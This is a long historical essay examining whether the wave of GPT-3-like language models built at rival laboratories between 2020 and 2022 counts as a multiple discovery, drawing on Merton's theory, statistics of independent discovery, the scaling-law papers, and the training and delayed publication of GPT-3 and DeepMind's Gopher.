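# Large language models built in parallel at rival laboratories, 2020 to 2022: were they a multiple discovery?

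## What a multiple discovery is and how to recognise one

A large language model is a neural network that its developer trains on a large amount of text until it predicts fairly well what comes next. In May 2020 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced one called GPT-3, about ten times the size of its nearest predecessor. By the end of 2022 about a dozen organisations in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China had trained models on a similar scale, most of them using much the same method. Some announced their model as soon as it was ready, while others kept theirs private for months after finishing it.

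A multiple discovery, or "multiple" for short, occurs when two or more people or groups reach the same result without relying on one another. Clusters of similar results, which are familiar in the history of science, can also form because one group found something and the rest followed. To tell the two apart, one has to know when each laboratory began, what its researchers had read by then, and what they took from others. Whether such models would have come soon without OpenAI is a separate question, because even a laboratory that copied GPT-3 might have built a similar model on its own a year later.

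### The models and how to measure them

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

Those two figures give a good estimate of the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the whole process took. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and in about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. So the total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

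6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. OpenAI's own estimate was 3.14 × 10^23.

The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of them on each token, so its total parameter count can greatly overstate its training compute. For example, a sparse model with a trillion parameters would have nearly six times as many as GPT-3. But if it used only 10 billion of them on each token and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, it would need about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventeenth of GPT-3's compute.

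Ben Cottier, who traced how these models spread between developers, calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, predicts each token from the ones before it, took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, and had enough data to approximately follow the established scaling laws. (A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.) Training GPT-3 took about three times the minimum compute. Cottier concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a developer can waste any amount of it.

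The definition is also coarse, so the number of multiples depends on how much detail is used to describe each result. A dozen models are the same thing if each is described as "a very large dense text predictor", but hardly any two are the same if the description includes their exact size, data and training settings. Anyone who claims a multiple has to say at which level of detail the results match.

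### Multiples and singletons

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such multiple discoveries and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

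The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave two preconditions for multiple discovery. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must have turned their attention to the problem. Merton also noted that one writer after another had discovered the idea of multiple discovery itself, and that some of its ingredients were already in Francis Bacon's work.

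Two years earlier, in his 1961 paper, Merton had argued that singletons, discoveries made only once, "are the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post from the University of Turku). People tend to see singletons as the normal case and multiples as curious coincidences. On Merton's hypothesis, all discoveries are in principle multiples. Henry Cavendish, for example, died leaving many findings that nobody knew of, and other scientists made them again. Had he published them, they would have looked like singletons.

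If Merton was right, a cluster of GPT-3-like models needs no special explanation, and it would have been stranger if GPT-3 had remained the only one. But his hypothesis is hard to test, because once a result is published, the people best able to find it independently hear of it and stop looking. After GPT-3 was published in May 2020, no well-informed laboratory could learn whether it would have reached the same result on its own.

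Merton wrote that discovery is inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified", because the record of a multiple usually leaves out the scientists who worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. For language models, the missing cases would be laboratories that had the computers and staff but never tried to build one or gave up.

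### Four routes to a similar model

A laboratory makes an independent discovery when it works from publicly available material without using its rival's result. Two teams can start from the same published network design and the same scaling experiments and still be independent of each other.

Follow-up work starts from the rival's published method, changes it somewhat, and aims to match or beat its performance. Cottier calls this incremental research, and most machine learning research proceeds this way. In a replication, the team tries to reproduce the same design with similar performance. It therefore has to explain differences from the original, or admit them as shortcomings, rather than present them as its contribution as a follow-up team would.

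Laboratories also learn from each other when engineers change employers. These engineers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as what to do when an expensive training run becomes unstable, or which promising ideas have already failed. Reference lists show little of this borrowing. A single project can also mix these routes, for example by copying a design, hiring someone who worked on the original, and adding an idea of its own.

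A laboratory that learned from GPT-3 only that the approach worked, and did everything else itself, fits none of these categories neatly. Norbert Wiener described a similar situation with the atomic bomb in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the one secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that it gave this away without hesitation. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Because many countries have able scientists and suitable laboratories, Wiener expected a "quasi-independent realization of the task" within a few years anywhere in the world.

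This is an existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done, which makes others more willing to attempt it even when nobody tells them how. "Quasi" is apt because the second team does its own physics or engineering, but might not have started or found the money without the first team's success.

Wiener gives a contrasting case from his own war work. An integral equation of a kind he had helped to solve came up in three military projects that were kept secret from one another. It took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to make the result available to all three, a delay of six months to a year and probably more. Secrecy made that work independent, whereas OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3's design and results, so its rivals learned both that such a model could be built and much of how to build it.

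The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, applied Wiener's passage to GPT-3 soon after its release. He paired it with a remark about large neural networks in general by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever said that the ideas already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and then "conviction" that the combination would work. What people learned from GPT-3 fits that description. The doubt beforehand was whether a network of 175 billion parameters would be worth the money. Few specialists can have doubted that someone could build one. Gwern admits he had thought that the gains from size were already tailing off, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. The GPT-3 paper reported that the gains continued as OpenAI had forecast.

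Wiener's "fifty per cent" is a figure of speech. The idea of an existence proof could be used to explain the work of every laboratory that had heard the news, so it should count as an explanation only where there is some sign that the news changed a decision, such as a project that began soon afterwards or a budget that suddenly grew.

### How common multiples are

Lists of famous cases show that multiples happen, but not how often, because nobody compiled them by counting all discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers the studies that tried to estimate the frequency.

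Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Of those who answered, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. The career figure is higher because a career contains many projects. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%.

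Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein reached a similar figure by a much cleaner method. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. The deposits show when two teams had each completed closely related work before either could read the other's paper. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The rate is far lower among patents. Until 2013, the United States Patent Office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 were true multiples, they would make up only about 0.02% of successful applications.

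Clancy uses such rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is a constant 2% a year, the probability that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is 0.97^20, or 54%. At either rate, an abandoned idea would more likely than not stay unpublished for two decades. If the 2% to 3% covers a two-year project instead of a single year, the probability rises to between 74% and 82%.

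This is hard to reconcile with Merton's claim that every discovery is a multiple in principle. It also treats all ideas alike, but Clancy warns that they differ. When Hill and Stein estimated in advance how many citations each protein structure would attract, they found that the promising ones drew many more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of a rival rises to 10%, the probability that an idea lies untouched for 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is probably a good deal of redundancy in the main lines of research and very little in the minor ones. The discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

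Before May 2020, most researchers seem to have seen a dense model the size of GPT-3 as an expensive bet with doubtful returns. A few months later, anyone could look up the results that showed its value. The rate of rediscovery after the announcement is therefore weak evidence of the rate before it.

The First World War offers rough evidence of what happens when scientists cannot read one another's work. A study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which Clancy summarises, found that the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% after 1914. The titles of papers from the two sides then grew less alike with each year of the war, as the two communities moved on to different topics instead of duplicating each other's work. So when a dozen laboratories converge on nearly the same design, shared reading should be the first explanation to consider.

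### Why a crowd of discoverers need not be independent

There is also a mathematical way into the problem. Suppose many people try for a discovery, each with a small chance of success, and none affects the others. The number who succeed, k, then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is the average number of successes per possible discovery. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined this model in a 1978 paper and spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples by hand. If μ is 1, about 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% have a single discoverer, 18% have two and 6% have three. The same chance process produces all these outcomes, so multiples can be common even when over a third of possible discoveries are never made. Large clusters are almost impossible, however, and twelve or more independent discoverers of the same thing would occur in fewer than one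 in a billion cases.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson curve with four collections of multiples: Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they drew from a database of some 40 million journal articles. In all four, big clusters were much more common than the Poisson model predicts, and a power law, in which frequency falls off slowly as clusters grow, fitted better. They conclude that Merton was right to believe in inevitability, although his mathematics was wrong.

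However, a long tail can arise in two ways. Discoveries may differ in how many people they attract, as they do in the protein data, so that μ is tiny for most and large for a few. In that case, every discoverer could still be independent. Alternatively, discoverers may influence one another, so that one success makes the next more likely. We cannot tell from a cluster's size which of these produced it. With GPT-3 the two are hard to separate, because OpenAI's success made the target attractive.

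The way Li and colleagues found their modern cases makes the difficulty plain. They used a "disruption" score:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

One study scored papers by comparing the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references with the numbers that cite both or only the references. A high score means that the paper has displaced the work it built on. The study took 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as versions of one breakthrough. There is decent evidence that such papers address the same problem. Among the top 2% of papers by score, a paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance.

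But a common ancestor shows only that two papers started from the same place. Whoever wrote the later one may have read the earlier one or worked with the people who wrote it. One of the study's examples is the double helix of DNA, which it says Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. Yet before he and Crick built their model, Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took under Franklin's supervision. By the study's reasoning, a dozen language-model papers that all drew on the GPT-3 paper and then displaced it would count as one discovery made independently a dozen times, even though everyone who wrote them had read the GPT-3 paper.

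Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a related problem with the score. In an extreme case, a single citation between two papers that share a breakthrough can lower the score from its maximum of 1 to its minimum of −1. The count could therefore miss two groups that worked separately and cited each other out of courtesy at the last moment. Their alternative measure recovers such pairs, but the papers they call "simultaneous" include cases where the same authors split one finding between two articles. Neither method was designed to establish what each group knew about the other's work.

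*Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), an essay in Measure for Measure, a newsletter on the history and practice of science, separates two meanings of independence that these studies treat as one. Researchers can be independent of each other without being independent of what their field already knows. None of the makers of GPT-3-like models was independent of the field's knowledge, because they all drew on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on several years of openly published language models built on it. The useful question is whether each laboratory was independent of GPT-3.

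### Tests for each case

The completion date is the firmest evidence. A model that finished training before May 2020 cannot have been influenced by GPT-3's announcement, while one that finished later may have been. The start date would be more informative, but developers seldom give it, so one usually has to estimate it from the completion date and the length of the training run. Publication dates are less reliable because they can trail completion by a year, so a model that looks like a late response to another may not be one.

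The next question is what the team knew when it began the project. A reference to GPT-3 in the paper proves only that the team had heard of it by the time they wrote the paper. Statements about why the project started are better evidence, though people recalling their motives afterward have some interest in looking original.

Copied settings can show that one team followed another. GPT-3's size follows from the choice of 96 layers, each working with lists of 12,288 numbers. A standard approximation for a transformer's parameters, 12 × 96 × 12,288², gives about 174 billion, and the table of tokens supplies most of the rest of the 175 billion. The scaling laws do not single out that total, so a rival model with 175 billion parameters was almost certainly sized to match GPT-3. Settings that both teams could have taken from older models are much weaker evidence of copying. Different settings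 do not show that a team worked independently, because follow-up work changes them on purpose.

Shared staff and shared software both carry knowledge between laboratories, but shared staff are stronger evidence that one project drew on another. A former OpenAI researcher on the team may have brought unpublished experience of the original project. Two laboratories that download the same public training code will resemble each other in many details even if neither has looked at the other's model.

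The last step is to identify what each laboratory added. A team may have taken its basic design from GPT-3 but independently found a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, or to train a model to follow instructions. If a second laboratory found the same improvement without knowing of the first, that improvement is a multiple even though neither underlying model is. The dates and borrowings therefore have to be checked separately for the model and for each idea in it.

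## GPT-3 and what rival laboratories already had in May 2020

By the spring of 2020, most of what a laboratory needed to build a very large language model was available without OpenAI. When OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had each described models with billions of parameters, and three research groups had published formulas for how neural networks improve with more data or size.

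### The models before GPT-3

All these models descend from Google's 2017 transformer, which works out how strongly each token in a passage should affect the others. Older recurrent networks read a text one token after another, whereas a transformer in training handles a whole passage at once, so a developer can spread the work over many processors. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters. The record then rose quickly:

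| Model | Maker | Published | Parameters | GPT-3's size relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 117 times |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 21 times |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 16 times |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 10 times |

Google trained T5 to restore stretches of text deleted from a passage, while the other models predict what comes next. Google had also announced Meena, a smaller conversational model, in January 2020.

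The record size for a language model grew elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, and GPT-3 raised it another tenfold three and a half months later. The amount of training text grew much less from GPT-2 to GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, reports 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3.

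Before May 2020, researchers looking at this record could reasonably conclude that the gains from larger models were shrinking. The public evidence from LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, supported this view. Turing-NLG was only 1.5 points better than a model half its size, which critics took as a sign that making everything larger by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) quote that verdict in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and reply that GPT-3 scored 76% on the same test, eight points above the previous best, and 86% when its prompt included worked examples.

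### Scaling laws as a possible multiple

The argument for spending so much on one model rested on scaling laws, and several groups found versions of these within about two years. For language models, these laws forecast the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Most of the laws are power laws, meaning that each doubling of a resource multiplies the loss by the same factor, slightly below one. The loss therefore keeps falling as the resource grows, but each further reduction by that factor takes twice as much additional resource as the one before.

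Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported the first of these studies from the Chinese search company Baidu. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the best model for every portion. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time and covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of data, D. For models that predict words, they found:

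loss ∝ D^(−0.066)

Doubling the text therefore lowers the loss by a little over 4%. Better network designs moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. The best model size also grew predictably, roughly as D^0.7, so models needed to grow more slowly than their data. The language models in these experiments were recurrent networks, not transformers.

In September 2019 a group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities put data and model size into one formula. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, used this as its core:

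error = a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the error that would remain even with unlimited data and size. Their models were tiny by industrial standards. The largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from about 100 million words. But when they fitted the formula to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the error of the larger language runs to within 0.5% on average.

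They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Since compute is proportional to N × D, one looks for the smallest product that reaches a given error. The answer is the point where

α × a × D^(−α) = β × b × N^(−β)

so the two sources of error, each weighted by its exponent, are equal. Anyone with enough processors could have measured the constants for large language models and read off the best size. The paper did not do so.

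OpenAI did, in work it published in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the table of tokens, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, when data is plentiful

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, when the model is large enough

By the first formula, going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should lower the loss by about 30%. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that as compute, C, increases, model size, N, should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of training text, D, only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

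As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks, this looks odd because data has the larger exponent and so seems to need more of the budget. A further formula, for runs of limited length, explains it. In that formula, the part of the loss due to short training shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for size. A somewhat longer run therefore gains most of the benefit of longer training, and the rest of the budget should go into parameters. DeepMind showed in 2022 that this rule gives too little weight to data, but in 2020 it was the best published guide, and it favoured very large models.

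Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged limits to their forecast. They calculated that their formulas would contradict one another at around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break by then. Training GPT-3 took over a third of that amount. Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. From January 2020, rivals could read that a much larger model would probably predict text better, but not what else it would do.

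### Did the groups know of one another?

Both of the later groups cite the Baidu paper. Kaplan and colleagues call that line of work perhaps the closest to their own, but disagree with it about how much data larger models need. For a model ten times larger, Baidu's exponent implies more than 25 times as much data, and OpenAI's implies between five and six times. So Baidu and OpenAI agreed that loss follows power laws but drew nearly opposite lessons about whether data or model size should grow faster.

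Staff as well as citations link the OpenAI study to the 2017 study. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI study, had worked at Baidu and co-written its 2016 paper on speech recognition with several people who later wrote the 2017 study. Hestness and colleagues name that speech paper as an early example of power-law gains from data. Someone at OpenAI very likely had this precedent in mind.

The 2019 and 2020 papers are the stronger candidate for a multiple discovery. Rosenfeld's group published four months before OpenAI and could not have read its paper. Kaplan and colleagues state in a footnote that the Rosenfeld paper appeared after they had completed their work, and that it makes similar predictions about the combined effect of size and data. Only OpenAI's own account supports this timing, and its researchers had months to revise their text after seeing the other paper. But nothing contradicts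 the footnote, and the two formulas are different enough that copying seems unlikely. The evidence suggests that two groups that knew Baidu's results took the same next step independently, though only OpenAI added empirical rules for allocating compute to large transformers.

DeepMind researchers later described a different pair as independent. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, that two groups "independently found power laws" relating loss to model size, one for recurrent networks and one for transformers. The transformer group is Kaplan's. The citation for the other group shows only a question mark, which usually indicates a broken reference, and the bibliography lists neither Hestness nor Rosenfeld. Baidu's recurrent networks fit the description best. If Rae and colleagues meant Baidu, their sentence is imprecise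 about model size, since Baidu fitted loss to the amount of data, and about independence, since OpenAI's researchers knew the Baidu paper by the time they published.

Other researchers describe a sequence in which each group built on the one before. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) credits Hestness's group with bringing the power law in data to wide attention, Rosenfeld's with adding model size and Kaplan's with adding compute, and traces the general idea of power laws in model size back at least to the 1980s. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Kaplan's group with the first systematic treatment of all three quantities in language modelling. This sequence matches the order of publication, but if OpenAI's footnote is accurate, Kaplan's group did not build on the work of Rosenfeld's.

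No laboratory could have derived these numbers from theory alone. Even in 2026, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), nobody knew what ultimately sets the exponent for data. A company had to run the experiments itself or, from January 2020, read about someone else's at much lower cost.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as a fairly direct enlargement of GPT-2. The one notable design change is in attention, the step in which the network relates tokens to each other. Layers alternate between considering the whole passage and considering only a band of nearby tokens, a technique from an earlier model called the Sparse Transformer. Despite the word "sparse", this does not make GPT-3 a mixture of experts. The network can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million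 to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and published the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each.

The paper also gives the mixture of training text, arranged here by how many times the model went through each source:

| Source | Passes through the source | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
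| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept the pages that resembled text of known quality and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. During training it drew more often on the sources it trusted most, so the model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Another laboratory could follow these steps for the web pages but not for the two book collections, which the paper describes only as "internet-based books corpora".

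OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, fewer than its scaling laws implied. The constants that Kaplan and colleagues published give a best size of roughly 300 to 500 billion for GPT-3's compute, depending on how one adjusts for batch size. OpenAI still followed the direction of the rule by training a very large model on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Of GPT-3's results, few-shot prompting depended most on the model's size. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In few-shot prompting, the user writes up to a few dozen solved examples into the input, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2, which got only 4% of answers right on Natural Questions, a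 test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 reached 15% with an instruction alone and 30% with examples. A fine-tuned version of T5 was still ahead at 37%, and GPT-3 also did badly on some tests of reading and inference. On TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 beat every fine-tuned system that answered without looking anything up.

On most tasks, adding examples to the prompt helped larger models more. The scaling laws had predicted the fall in loss, which continued with only a slight deviation over another hundredfold increase in compute. They had not predicted few-shot learning, which was therefore the part of the GPT-3 paper that a well-read competitor was least likely to know already.

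OpenAI did not release the model's trained parameters, known as weights, or its training software. Brown and colleagues mention that they split the model across processors by dividing individual matrix multiplications and by placing different layers on different chips. They used Nvidia's V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Other laboratories could find a working method of dividing a large model in Nvidia's Megatron paper, which DeepMind later cited for Gopher. Rivals still had to write or adapt the code, find the processors and learn to keep a long training run stable.

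According to the paper, OpenAI tried to delete the questions and answers of its test sets from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. When the team found out, retraining the model was too expensive, so it estimated the effect on the scores instead.

### Seven months of silence

The GPT-3 paper does not state when training ended. Ben Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it ended around October 2019. The footnote in the scaling-law paper fits this guess, because it implies that OpenAI had finished that research before the Rosenfeld paper came out in late September. OpenAI could then have used the compute rule from that research for GPT-3 long before outsiders saw it. If Cottier is right, OpenAI finished GPT-3 at about the time Google published T5, and about four months before Microsoft announced Turing-NLG as the largest model yet.

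About seven months then passed before publication. Cottier estimates that the team could have had the paper ready four months sooner if it had hurried, and thinks it held back partly to understand the model's possible harms before giving others access. One OpenAI staff member, however, feared that a rival would publish first, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work.

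That fear is some evidence that people inside OpenAI, who knew how little of the method was secret, thought others could achieve the same result. It is not evidence that any rival was close, and Cottier could not establish whether the worry was justified. During those seven months no competitor announced a dense model even a fifth as large as GPT-3, although Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all shown that they could train models with billions of parameters. From January they could also read the scaling laws, but four months is a short time to plan, train and write up such a model, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of what they would have done with another year.

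### How the news spread

Specialists could read the GPT-3 paper from the end of May, but few seemed excited. OpenAI published no blog post alongside it. Gwern, writing soon afterwards, thought the announcement had "sunk almost without a trace" and found most of the little public discussion dismissive. He partly blamed the standard tests, because scores on LAMBADA and similar benchmarks would not lead a reader to expect the poems, jokes and mostly working programming tutorials that the model could write.

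In June OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access through an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive a continuation without the customer ever holding the weights. By July people were posting the results online, and many who had not read the 70-page paper could see its significance. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper. At the workshop that October, participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come just from a larger model and more text, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

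The lag affects how one dates GPT-3's influence on other laboratories. A research team might have changed its plans in June after reading the paper, while the executives who controlled its budget may not have noticed GPT-3 until July or later. Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course at all, let alone start an arms race.

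## DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2020 and published a year later

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has the best claim to have been working towards a model like GPT-3 at the same time as OpenAI. It finished training Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Only OpenAI had announced such a model by then, and DeepMind kept Gopher private for another year.

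### Two dates a year apart

Rae and colleagues report that the main training run took 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips at a data centre in Georgia. If the run was continuous, it lasted a little over 38 days, so it began by about 22 November and ended no earlier than about 9 December. The team had gathered its web pages and computer code that November.

DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021 in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger 2021). The announcement also covered work on the ethical risks of language models and on retrieval, a method in which a model looks up relevant passages while it makes predictions.

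Gopher was therefore published 18 months after GPT-3, and also after Naver's HyperCLOVA in South Korea, AI21's Jurassic-1 in Israel, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. These dates make Gopher seem to have followed all four models, and the Gopher paper strengthens that impression by comparing it with Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG as if they were predecessors. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing ultra-large models on many tasks. But DeepMind had trained Gopher a year earlier, and GPT-3 was the only one of these models it could have read about beforehand.

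The delay misled forecasters too. In September 2021, 73 of them predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on MMLU, a set of 57 exams in school and professional subjects. Their average forecast was 57% for June 2022 and 63% for June 2023. Gopher, which had existed for nine months by then, scores 60%.

OpenAI still finished first, by about 14 months if Cottier's low-confidence guess of October 2019 for GPT-3 is right. The public dates are 18 months apart, but DeepMind had a larger model of its own only seven months after GPT-3 became known.

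Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told him that the company withheld the weights, data and training code to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier supposes that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason. That is plausible, although Irving's explanation covered only the withheld materials. Testing must also have taken up part of the year, since the paper includes a long analysis of toxic and biased output and uses some benchmarks that did not exist when training ended. Commercial secrecy is a third possibility. Slashdot, summarising press reports in April 2025, described a six-month embargo at DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI, but that policy belongs to a later and more competitive period.

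### What Gopher took from the GPT models

DeepMind's team started from the published design of GPT-2 and changed two parts of it. Both changes came from papers that other researchers had published in 2019.

One concerns normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. GPT-2 subtracts the average from each list of numbers and then divides by their spread. Gopher uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

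x_i → g_i × x_i / √(mean of x²)

Here g_i is a scale factor that the network learns. The other change is that Gopher represents word order by the distance between two tokens when it relates them to each other, whereas GPT-2 labels each token with its absolute position in the passage. Gopher can therefore handle passages longer than any it was trained on. DeepMind did not adopt GPT-3's alternating attention pattern.

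The training settings are much closer to GPT-3:

| | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Longest passage in training | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Layers | 96 | 80 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP |

DeepMind almost certainly had the table of model settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to hand when it planned this family of models. The matching 300 billion tokens could be a coincidence of round numbers, but that is a less likely explanation for the settings of the five smaller models DeepMind trained for comparison. The one with 7.1 billion parameters has the same number of layers (32), width (4,096), batch size (2 million tokens) and peak learning rate (0.00012) as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. These values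 cannot have come from GPT-2, which was far smaller. DeepMind chose its own shape for the largest model, with fewer and wider layers than GPT-3.

OpenAI had published little about how to keep such a run going, so DeepMind had to do this engineering itself. It wrote its code in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and Haiku, its own library for building neural networks. The parameters and the records that the training procedure keeps about them filled 2.5 tebibytes. Each TPUv3 core had 16 gibibytes of memory, so storing them took at least 160 cores. The team divided the model among the chips and discarded intermediate results, recalculating them when needed. That recalculation took 17% of the training time and partly explains why DeepMind's own compute figure, 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, is higher than the one in the table.

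Most of these techniques came from published work by Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. But the team learned for itself that Adafactor, a training algorithm that saves memory, became less stable as models grew. It discovered only afterwards that storing the parameters at low precision had reduced performance somewhat.

### The training data

DeepMind departed furthest from OpenAI in its data. Its collection, MassiveText, holds about 2.35 trillion tokens of almost entirely English text, and Gopher trained on an eighth of it. Scarcity was therefore not the reason why Gopher had barely one token per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind itself later showed to be far too low. The last column here follows from the other two:

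| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own selection of web pages) | 48% | 506 billion | 0.28 |
| Books | 27% | 560 billion | 0.14 |
| C4 (a public selection of web pages) | 10% | 182 billion | 0.16 |
| News | 10% | 676 billion | 0.04 |
| Code from GitHub | 3% | 422 billion | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 4 billion | 1.5 |

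Rae and colleagues selected web pages using simple rules rather than by their resemblance to trusted text, as OpenAI had done, because OpenAI's method could favour some groups of writers and erase dialects. A page had to contain 50 to 100,000 words, average three to ten letters per word, and include at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed pages that repeated themselves. The team then deleted near-duplicates, defined as documents that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences.

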